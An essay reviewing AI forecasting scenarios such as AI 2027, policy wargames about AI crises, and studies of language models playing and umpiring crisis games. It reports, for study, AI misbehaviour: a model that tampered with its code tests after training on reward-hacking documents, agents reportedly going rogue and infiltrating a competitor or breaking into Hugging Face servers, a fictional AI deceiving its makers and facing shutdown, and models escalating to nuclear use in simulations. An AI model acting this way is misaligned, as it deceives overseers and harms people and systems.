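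Some of his correct predictions were quite specific. In the 2023 chapter, companies earn enough from large models to recover the cost of training them within about a year. In 2024, the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, close to outside estimates for the largest runs by then. In 2025, developers care less about making models bigger and more about having them work longer before answering, which is a fair description of that year's reasoning models.

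In early 2026 the editor Clara Collier went through the rest of the story with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He claimed the arrival of AI assistants as a success and conceded several failures. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He had expected developers to produce useful agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. He had also imagined assistants that play video games with their users, and admitted that he should have worked out what that would cost.

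Kokotajlo's largest error was about society. In the story, political groups use AI for propaganda and censorship so effectively that by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, and a "Christian Coalition" has its own email, payments and news. He first said that governments and companies had been slower to misuse AI than he feared, then said he was no longer sure of that. He suggested that the technology companies might have changed sides for political reasons that had little to do with AI, and that the propaganda might be more effective than anybody can measure. The second suggestion could be true, but it would be hard to count in his favour.

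The 2025 grader also had the impression that the technical claims were generally more accurate than the social ones. There are exceptions, such as Kokotajlo's prediction of American controls on chip exports to China, though he placed them in 2024 and they came in 2022. But the pattern matters to anybody who uses stories to anticipate how officials and the public will respond, because the stories have been accurate mostly about technology. Political decisions are harder to predict than technical progress because they depend on particular people rather than on trends a writer can extend.

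### How fast is reality moving through *AI 2027*?

AI Futures Project grades its story *AI 2027* by pace. If a number rises by ten points over a period in the story but by five in reality, reality is moving at half the story's speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the story's pace and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

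The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The leading company's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at roughly $20 billion a year against $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The gap between the top American companies was up to two months, compared with three to nine months in the story.

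The overall result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. Averaging the predictions one by one would have given 75 per cent. For one important measure, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the pace was 104 per cent against a typical run of the authors' forecasting model and 66 per cent against a curve they had published by mistake.

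By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's speed. Part of the increase since February may be a real acceleration, but they had also dropped some old items from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores, and SWE-bench had been among the worst results in the first grading. Changing the list makes the two estimates harder to compare.

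They considered the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate. Besides the missing Chinese nationalisation, it has the fictional company secure against criminal gangs and its own disgruntled staff by mid-2026. They doubted that real companies were that secure, since these were not yet protected against their own AI agents. The estimates that China had about 12 per cent of AI computing power and trailed by about half a year were both reasonably accurate. The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey they had chosen. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than it had been a year before. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to look for such explanations when their forecasts are wrong.

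The technical forecasts again did better than those about politics, security and the public. The August grading also came before the period covered by the late 2026 chapter, in which the American stock market rises 30 per cent over the year, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

Some people with no stake in *AI 2027* have come to find it more plausible. Forecasters from FutureSearch studied its models before publication, found the scenario far-fetched, and predicted slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, the firm described many of the scenario's specific predictions as close to reality. An unaffiliated researcher runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which lists evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its status.

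When the authors published the story, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates, the middle of the range they thought likely, were somewhat later. During 2025 they moved those estimates later, and in early 2026 they moved them earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this level when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. At three-quarters of the story's pace, that would happen in mid-2027.

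None of this tests the most disputed part of *AI 2027*, in which AIs deceive their makers on a large scale and a committee has to decide whether to shut one down. Those events come after the end of 2026 in the story. A writer can be right about revenue and coding for two years and still be wrong about what happens when the systems surpass people. Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either" when Collier asked how much the success of the 2021 story should increase her trust in the later one.

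### Why detail persuades, and why it should not

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, though both were below one per cent. But relations are suspended in every case where both events happen, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine, and people mistake ease of imagining for likelihood.

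Stories work by supplying reasons of this kind. "China Wakes Up" can serve as an example, with invented odds. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a Chinese company is within about six months of the American leader, and a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would then merge the country's AI research, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. If a government that did this would have a 5 per cent chance of choosing the Tianwan nuclear power plant for its data centre, the chance of all three is about 1 per cent. For many readers the plant makes the passage more convincing, because it suggests that the writers have looked into the subject, but it also makes the passage twenty times less likely to come true.

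Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a fully worked-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, and said he regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He gave two main reasons for writing them anyway. First, people who argue about abstractions such as a "fast takeoff" often mean different things, and stories let them show each other what they have in mind. Second, writing a story can change the writer's mind, either because the plot has holes that nobody can fix or because a possibility that seemed crazy turns out to consist of steps that each make sense. He said he only thought to ask how chatbots would learn to describe their own feelings because he reached that point while writing the 2021 story.

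The first reason seems right. The second holds when the writer finds a contradiction, since a future that nobody can describe without one deserves less belief. It is weaker when the writer finds none. Ten steps that each have an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, have only an 11 per cent chance of all happening, and a reader who finds each step plausible will probably feel much more confident than that. Writers can correct for this by telling the rival stories in equal detail, since those would gain plausibility in the same way.

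Grading a scenario by its share of correct sentences gives every error the same weight, though some errors affect the story much more than others. If China had built its data centre somewhere other than Tianwan, nothing later in *AI 2027* would change. But if Beijing never merges its AI companies, the Chinese project has less computing power and the American company has less reason to hurry, which changes the race on which the ending depends.

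These distinctions matter more as the audience grows. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. Most of them will remember the plot, and few are likely to have checked the forecasts behind it.

### Can the stories change the machines?

These stories also end up in the text that language models learn from. If a model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from stories about rebellious machines, warnings about misaligned AI could help produce it. People who write scenarios have worried about this for years, and researchers have begun to test whether it happens.

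In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers further trained existing models on invented documents about "reward hacking", or getting a high score by cheating at the task. Some models were trained on documents in which Anthropic's models often do this, and others on documents in which they seldom do. None of the documents showed how to cheat. Models trained on the first kind flattered users more, and one tampered with the tests meant to check its code. The kind of training companies use before release then removed the worst behaviour.

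Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how much discussion of AI the training text contained. They then gave the models situations in which an AI could behave well or badly. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI raised the rate, and adding documents about AI that behaves well cut it to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but did not remove them.

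These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and choosing an answer to a question about an imagined situation is quite different from acting badly in a real one. The researchers also added many documents written for the purpose, so the result doesn't show what one widely read story would do. Still, this is the most direct evidence that such text matters. Good examples helped more than bad ones hurt, which favours writing more stories like the Future of Life Institute's over stopping the warnings. Companies can also keep particular documents out of their training data, so a scenario written to alert officials need not influence the next model.

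## What do the exercises say about companies and the public?

Kokotajlo's 2021 story was weakest on how society would react to AI, and most games share that weakness because nobody in them plays the public. In Intelligence Rising, public feeling is part of a stability score that the facilitator adjusts, and dice decide the elections. In the FlowGPT exercises, the public was an audience that ministers could choose whether to warn. One exception is The Endgame, the Berkeley megagame, where three players played the public and launched a coup. Organizers don't usually aim the games at the general public either. RAND describes its Day After games as preparation for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, and CIGI drew its Ottawa participants from government, academia and business.

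Officials in a crisis see the public as a mood, made up of polls, crowds and calls from worried members of Congress. In an exercise, the scenario's writer chooses that mood. If the briefing describes panic, the players plan for panic, and they may go home believing that people would panic about AI, though the exercise did not test whether they would.

### Societal Warfare

RAND built one scenario around public anger. In Societal Warfare, China runs a coordinated influence campaign in the United States that exploits Americans' existing complaints that AI takes jobs and isn't safe. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) describe seven games in which former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's senior advisers.

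The players concluded that the hostile messages worked because the people they reached already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were especially convincing. Suppose a fake video shows an AI company hiding a fatal accident. The government can correct people who believe it because it is well made, but it will change few minds among those who expect such companies to hide accidents and also distrust the government. RAND therefore recommends building trust beforehand through retraining for workers, stronger communities, better public understanding of AI, and credible safety commitments from companies. These measures take years, so they would be of little use to a committee that first meets after the campaign has begun.

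This explanation is plausible, but the players couldn't observe whether it was true. RAND wrote the campaign into the scenario, and nobody played a laid-off worker deciding whether to believe a message, so the players were explaining the behaviour of an invented public. As officials and academics, they might well prefer an explanation in which the audience's attitude matters more than the argument.

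Treating public trust as a matter of national security also risks mistaking the worries many people already have about jobs and safety for Chinese influence. The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and both from hacking and sabotage. Someone demonstrating outside a data centre may have lost a job to AI and also be repeating a slogan that Chinese accounts spread. A committee that can't separate these cases could crack down on lawful protesters or dismiss a real attack as a protest. A player in the role of a protest organiser could have pressed the committee on this.

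State and local officials may be the first to face such a campaign. The players thought these officials might have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or an understanding of the AI systems involved. For example, a county sheriff might treat a fire at a data centre as ordinary arson, and only somebody who knew of similar fires in three other states would see a pattern. RAND recommends deciding in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state lines. But everyone in the game sat on a federal committee, so the games show only the federal view of this problem. A governor and a police chief might have asked for different things, especially since the states and Washington already disagree about who should regulate AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI*, seventeen Republican governors signed a request to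 remove a federal provision on the subject.

### Business and civil society leaders as players

According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, players in RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario act as leaders of businesses and of civil society organisations, such as unions, charities, professional bodies and community groups, and deal with problems caused by AI. RAND has published many of the results of these games in reports that combine several scenarios, so it is hard to tell which concerns arose because the players were speaking for companies and charities.

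Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) combine the scenario with games about an economic crisis. In nearly all of these 26 sessions, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of work faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose. An example with invented figures shows how revenue could fall. A firm employs 100 people at $60,000 each, and the government collects a quarter of their pay, or $1.5 million, in tax. The firm replaces them with AI that costs $2 million a year, so its profits rise by $4 million. At the American federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the government collects $840,000 on that increase. Even if the whole $2 million were taxable profit for the AI supplier, total tax would be only $1.26 million, and 100 people would be looking for work. If the supplier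 moves its profits abroad, the government collects even less, which helps to explain why RAND recommends international coordination on taxing AI.

The players repeatedly feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process. They also found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean falling behind economically and strategically. RAND suggests trying out shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more paid care work before a crisis, while there is time to debate them.

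*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to identify steps that are possible under existing law. Developers, cloud providers and firms that use AI for risky purposes could set up separate AI risk teams with a formal way to raise alarms. A smaller firm could start by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where it uses AI, and making sure that a person can override important decisions. Large buyers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. For instance, a hospital group could refuse to buy a system without evidence of testing. Unions, employers and community groups could plan for job losses and give people information they trust.

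Companies can adopt these measures without waiting for Congress, but only if they accept costs that their competitors may avoid. A hospital group that insists on testing may pay more than a rival that doesn't, unless insurers charge the rival more. An override protects people only while the system responds to it. A union leader who takes part is closer to the public than a cabinet secretary, but speaks for members and isn't one of the people who lose their jobs.

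### Animal campaigners in an AGI crisis

In Sentient Futures' Warsaw game, leaders of the animal movement tested whether their usual campaigning would still work amid rapid AI progress and international tension. The organisers assigned roles based on what each player knew, so those playing campaigners had real campaigning experience.

At the start of one exercise, China was promoting Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Mass campaigns against it in several African regions had little effect on shoppers, who cared more that the chicken was cheap and available. An attempted undercover investigation in China also failed. The European Union had more success when it blocked the chicken under its own regulations, and China offered a cage-free version to get into the market.

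The campaigners lost mainly because everyone else became afraid. As unemployment, food prices and the risk of war rose, governments wanted cheap and reliable food, and arguments about animal welfare carried less weight. The US government had banned cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, in the first round. Later, largely after lobbying by the meat industry, it revoked or froze the charitable tax status of some animal groups. Major funders paused their support for animal rights organisations. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president, and parts of the media and the public treated the attacker as an anti-hero. The campaigners' one success against an AI developer, a strike by its vegan staff, ended once AGI made the strikers replaceable.

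Some of what the campaigners wanted happened for other reasons. Outside the United States, governments and investors funded alternatives to meat because they feared food shortages. Newly rich employees of AI companies who sympathised with the movement gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. The organisers concluded that campaigners should plan for such windfalls, learn to argue in terms of food security, prepare to organise workers displaced by AI, and build relationships with AI companies. The last two could conflict, since displaced workers may want a movement that fights those companies.

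The game's design made public pressure look weak. Even a good campaign has little chance in four rounds if it needs years to change opinion. The game had no consumer roles, so other people in the room decided how shoppers would respond. They may have been right, but the result reflects what animal campaigners believe about shoppers. One participant admitted that the animal groups had been badly underprepared and had probably arrived without a strategy. Running the game again with a plan written in advance would help show whether the tactics were ineffective or the groups were just unprepared.

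### What AI companies rehearse

Outsiders know much less about the exercises that AI companies run themselves. Axios reported in October 2026, in an article that Ya Libnan reprinted, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which an AI catastrophe leads to a public and political revolt. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI described its exercises as preparation, and Anthropic declined to comment.

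The planners expect people to look for someone to blame whether AI agents escape from a company's internal tests or a criminal misuses a public model. Before the November midterm elections, they assumed that Democrats would gain strength and quickly try to shut AI down. They assumed a shutdown would be difficult because few lawmakers understand the technology, the economy depends on building data centres, and nobody can take back open-weight models people have already downloaded. Proposals included a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development, and a compulsory off switch, which had some support in both parties and in the industry. Experts doubted that anyone could switch off every AI system.

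According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies seem to expect public anger to reach them through legislation. Lawmakers who understand AI may write better laws, but companies that rehearse a public revolt also learn which laws to propose before anyone else does. Axios didn't describe any scenarios, players or results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone plays an angry bank customer or whether an exercise has ever led a company to delay a product. Google DeepMind has been more open about Science 2030, but that game deals with research rather than a public revolt.

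Not everyone accepts the companies' premise. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* pairs the Axios report with a warning from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

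### An hour's exercise for ordinary organisations

Advice for chief executives outside the AI industry can be just as dramatic. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026) describes scenarios ranging from superintelligence in 2027 to a political movement to shut AI down. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide published in January, instead covers problems that a small firm could face next week.

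Three to five people, including a facilitator who needn't be senior or know much about AI, spend an hour on one of three stories. In the first, a chatbot starts giving customers misleading information. In the second, an AI tool that screens job applicants prompts concerns about discrimination. In the third, a grant application that staff drafted with AI contains inaccurate citations and claims. Players first see the story on the day of the exercise. The hour consists of a ten-minute introduction, ten minutes of discussion, thirty minutes of "injects" (updates that add pressure), and ten minutes to agree on what to do. The facilitator promises not to blame individuals.

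The most useful instruction is for the facilitator to follow up on vague answers. If somebody says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. A company can look for that policy the same afternoon, whereas a Principals Committee cannot check its conclusions about a rogue AI. The group leaves with up to three problems and one to three actions it could realistically make progress on within a few months.

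The exercise covers much less than the RAND games. The centre tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works, so a group will discuss who supervises Sam without learning whether that person could spot its mistakes. Customers and rejected job applicants don't take part either, so the staff have to imagine their complaints.

### How real people reacted in 2026

Societal Warfare starts from widespread public distrust, and Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) gives some support for that. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26 per cent viewed AI positively, with a margin of error of about three points. But the other 74 per cent includes people with neutral or no opinions, and disliking AI isn't the same as distrusting the government's account of an attack. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election,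 so they were already worried about a revolt well before any catastrophe.

In September 2026, people panicked online about AI without a disaster to set it off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces the alarm to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. The post led millions of people to discover that AI researchers routinely put the odds of human extinction at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had gone rogue and infiltrated a competitor. The disclosure may have added to the alarm, but Axios attributes the shock to the researchers' estimates. Companies that plan for public anger after a catastrophe may therefore be unprepared for alarm that starts before one.

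As far as the reporting shows, violence has also occurred without a foreign campaign like the one in Societal Warfare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists two attacks in one week of April on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign of growing resentment of AI. The animal campaigners' game, with its lone attacker, is the closer match because the target was a person and not a data centre.

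Much of the year's discontent was milder than anything in the games. Graduating students booed speakers who mentioned AI, and Axios saw a similar mood inside companies when Microsoft reportedly cut back on licences for an AI coding tool. Electricity bills were another source of discontent. President Trump announced a pledge, signed by seven of the largest AI companies, under which technology companies pay for the extra power their data centres need so that local communities don't. The Atlantic Council saw such steps as a sign that the administration was beginning to recognise public resistance. RAND's researchers expect AI policy to develop mainly in response to crises, but here ordinary complaints seem to have changed policy without a crisis.

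The largest events in the exercises can't be compared with real ones, because no AI incident has yet cut off power or banking for a large population, and AI has not destroyed jobs as fast as the economic games assume. The theft of data from South Korean bank customers is a smaller real case, but accounts of it cover the hacker rather than the customers' reactions. A Democratic aide told Axios that Washington had set aside party differences during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis. The 2008 case gives less support to the expectation that public anger will decide the outcome, because Congress rescued banks that much of the public blamed.

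RAND could run an inexpensive survey that shows the Societal Warfare briefing to a representative sample of Americans and asks what they would believe and do. It could then compare the answers with what its players expected. The answers would come from the public itself, though they would be rough because people are poor judges of how they would behave in an emergency.

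## Can language models take the place of human players?

A scenario game needs its players in one place for hours, and the 43 games in the Intelligence Rising study took four years to accumulate. Organisers can rarely replay a game to see what a different president would have done. Language models could play the presidents and ministers, as well as the AGI, and could repeat a game hundreds of times while the organisers change one detail at a time.

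Computers have played wargames for decades, mostly games with a fixed list of moves. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but included more use of nuclear weapons. Those programs couldn't handle tabletop exercises, where a player can propose anything and somebody has to work out what would follow, but language models can at least attempt them.

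### How Snow Globe runs a game

Snow Globe is a free program from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how it works. The organisers write a scenario and, for each player, a persona that briefly describes who the player is and what they want. Each turn, the program sends a model the persona, a record of the game so far and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model replies in ordinary sentences. In a team, one member combines the others' replies into a single decision.

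A model also acts as umpire. It receives all the players' plans, with an instruction to turn them into a story of what happens over the period the turn represents, such as a month. Real crises include events that no leader ordered, such as riots, and Hogan and Brennen could get the model to include such events by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction. The story is added to the record, and the next turn begins. When the umpire does badly, it usually repeats itself or describes plans that the players never made.

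A person can take over any of these jobs by typing into a web page. An official could face a simulated opponent or lead a staff of simulated advisers with different personas.

Hogan and Brennen tried the program on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws an AI incident at random, then a series of complications, and decides how to respond to each. One model stood in for the whole group. It considered people and institutions as well as the technical fault, and finished in under a minute, while a small group of people might take twenty minutes. But much of what RAND learned from its committees came from their disagreements, for instance about what AGI meant, and a single model has no other players to disagree with.

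They also simulated a territorial crisis between two invented countries, 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Fighting broke out in one run when both personas were meant to avoid war at all costs, in four when one leader was willing to start a war, and in 14 when both were. These personas are close to direct instructions, so the result mainly shows that models do what they are told.

In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA ran a Snow Globe game in which six people used AI assistants while planning a response to an international crisis. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published that December in the CIA's journal, reports the lessons. In a rehearsal with a small model, players expected the assistants to look up current events, as ChatGPT does, and some became frustrated. The organisers switched to the larger GPT-4o and wrote a user guide. They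 had also tried giving each player a personalised assistant, but these behaved much alike, so they offered six ready-made personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist. Players seemed to dislike long answers.

Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents thought their assistant seemed accurate, but accuracy is hard to judge in a scenario about invented countries.

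In addition, the small model often recommended negotiation even when its persona called for something else, which is a more serious fault if models are to replace players. GPT-3.5 did this less. An organiser who used a model with this fault to play a general might wrongly conclude that generals prefer to negotiate.

### Nuclear crises, with and without orders to win

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, found the opposite tendency in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

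Every turn had three phases. A model first reflected on the situation and on whether its opponent's statements were believable, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models wrote out their reasoning at each phase, producing about 780,000 words over the tournament.

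In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, usually through restraint, and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne admits that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

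Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold. The 95 per cent figure counts games in which either side crossed it at least once. Individual models crossed it in 64 to 86 per cent of their games.

The rules encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. A player who made a concession while the other side stood firm would move closer to defeat, and the scoring didn't reward keeping the population alive. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing the words "this opportunity may not come again" from its instructions. But the rules can't fully explain the escalation, because the three models behaved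 differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, got a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the models set their own aims and wrote their own moves, and they avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

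They ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no menu of moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. A comparison of their second and third versions suggests that the goal did. The Snow Globe crisis also suggests this, since the models there wrote their own moves too, and war depended heavily on the goals the organisers had given the leaders.

Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. They think writers on nuclear strategy have said much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and that governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Payne suspects that later training, in which people reward answers they judge helpful and harmless, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome. For an earlier paper, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf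 Large Language Models* (2025), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 set moves. All five models escalated, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the most escalatory was the only one without that kind of training. This gives Payne's suspicion some support, but a single model is weak evidence.

League and Dawson propose a test that would separate some of these causes. It would run one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times. The model would choose from a menu in some runs and write its own moves in others. In each format, it would sometimes choose its own goal and sometimes receive one. If nuclear use varied with the assigned goal, Payne's 95 per cent would be stronger evidence about his game than about his models.

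### Models and people in the same game

Testing whether models play as people would requires having both play the same game. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or research, and organised them into 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. OpenAI models then simulated similar teams with the same briefing and the same 21 possible actions.

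GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human players did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for the newer GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although Snow Globe's hawks and doves behaved very differently. This is probably because Snow Globe's personas gave each leader a goal, while Lamparth and colleagues described the characters of a team's members. In the team discussions that the models wrote, the members kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony".

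The most recent comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026), tests six models from late 2025 and 2026 on four crisis simulations that graduate students had played at American universities. Three of the simulations are international and one is about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same reading material and menus of actions.

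| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so a player picking at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The best models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

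Solopova and colleagues conclude that models drift away from human choices as a crisis develops. The drop in agreement may have two other causes. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but the prompt asked each model for both rounds in a single answer, so the models apparently chose without knowing those results. The wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, also had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. A fairer test would give the models the results too, and would add a second group of students for each role, because nobody knows how often two groups of people would agree.

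The models, like the students, chose harsher actions in the second round, but they usually explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. An organiser who read only the explanations might overestimate how peaceful the models were.

More capable models won't necessarily be better stand-ins for human players. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, even the weakest group of people outscored the best model by nearly 29 points. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model that plays better than an official is no more useful for predicting what the official will do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research on simpler games. Some studies find that models resemble people on average, and others find that more capable models vary less in their choices. People respond to a crisis in many different ways, and organisers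 want to see that variety.

Most studies don't compare language models with human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 games about Greenland played by eight models, and acknowledges that no people have played the same game.

### Models as umpires

A model can also replace the facilitator while people play. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak. The players negotiated with one another, and the author, playing the United States, refused to let Russian scientists travel freely to and from a joint laboratory in Alaska. The author also publicly offered American states $3 trillion in stimulus if they accepted federal authority. The next turn's briefing included 14 invented news items, more than human umpires could easily write between turns, and one of them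 described trouble with the stimulus.

It is harder to tell whether a model's rulings are sound. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested their consistency using a game about a real incident of July 2026, in which AI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Epstein kept the players' 378 scripted actions and every die roll the same, so only the umpire could change a result.

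In one example, a player gives an action a 60 per cent chance of working and rolls a 10 on a 20-sided die. Under the rulebook, the player needs a 9 and gets a bonus of two for good arguments, so the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set the target, it chose 12 and gave no bonus, so the action failed.

Epstein then had the same models judge the same actions again. When Gemini or Claude Opus 5 set the targets freely, 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes changed on the second attempt, or about six of the 42 actions in each game. When the models started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it, 3 to 6 per cent changed. A panel of four models overturned 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of these changes cancelled out and the number of successes rose by only eight, so an organiser comparing only success rates would have missed most of them.

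Some of the game's conclusions were more fragile than others. The next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. That conclusion depended on 15 rulings, while the players' adoption of a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190. The players adopted the condition in all nine games under every umpire the first time, and in eight of nine in one repeat.

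Epstein had no human umpires for comparison, so these figures don't show that models are less consistent than people. Intelligence Rising's facilitators also ruled differently on similar moves. Organisers can at least measure this inconsistency in a model by erasing its memory of the first ruling and asking again. The panel's models could say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the panel's outcome was no more likely to differ from the rulebook's on the actions its members disagreed about most.

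### What games between models are evidence of

Panda and Reddie's main objection would hold even if the models were consistent. They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement, and games between models produce data about models instead. Human players bring habits from their careers and knowledge they have never written down, and the debriefing afterwards helps to show why they decided as they did. Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat a game as a search for the best strategy, which software can run faster.

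League and Dawson agree with that last point but think machine decisions are worth studying in their own right. They would define wargames as a way to study any decision-maker, because they expect people and AI systems to make more decisions together. They also object to comparing models with an ideal player, since human players have biases and bad days, and games make them more eager to act than real officials. Organisers can't control these factors, but they can specify a model's background and repeat the game.

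League and Dawson point out that repetition has limits. A thousand runs of one model will repeat that model's bias. Payne likewise thinks that simulations can help analysts only if researchers first check them against known patterns of human reasoning. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) doesn't aim to show that models mirror human leaders.

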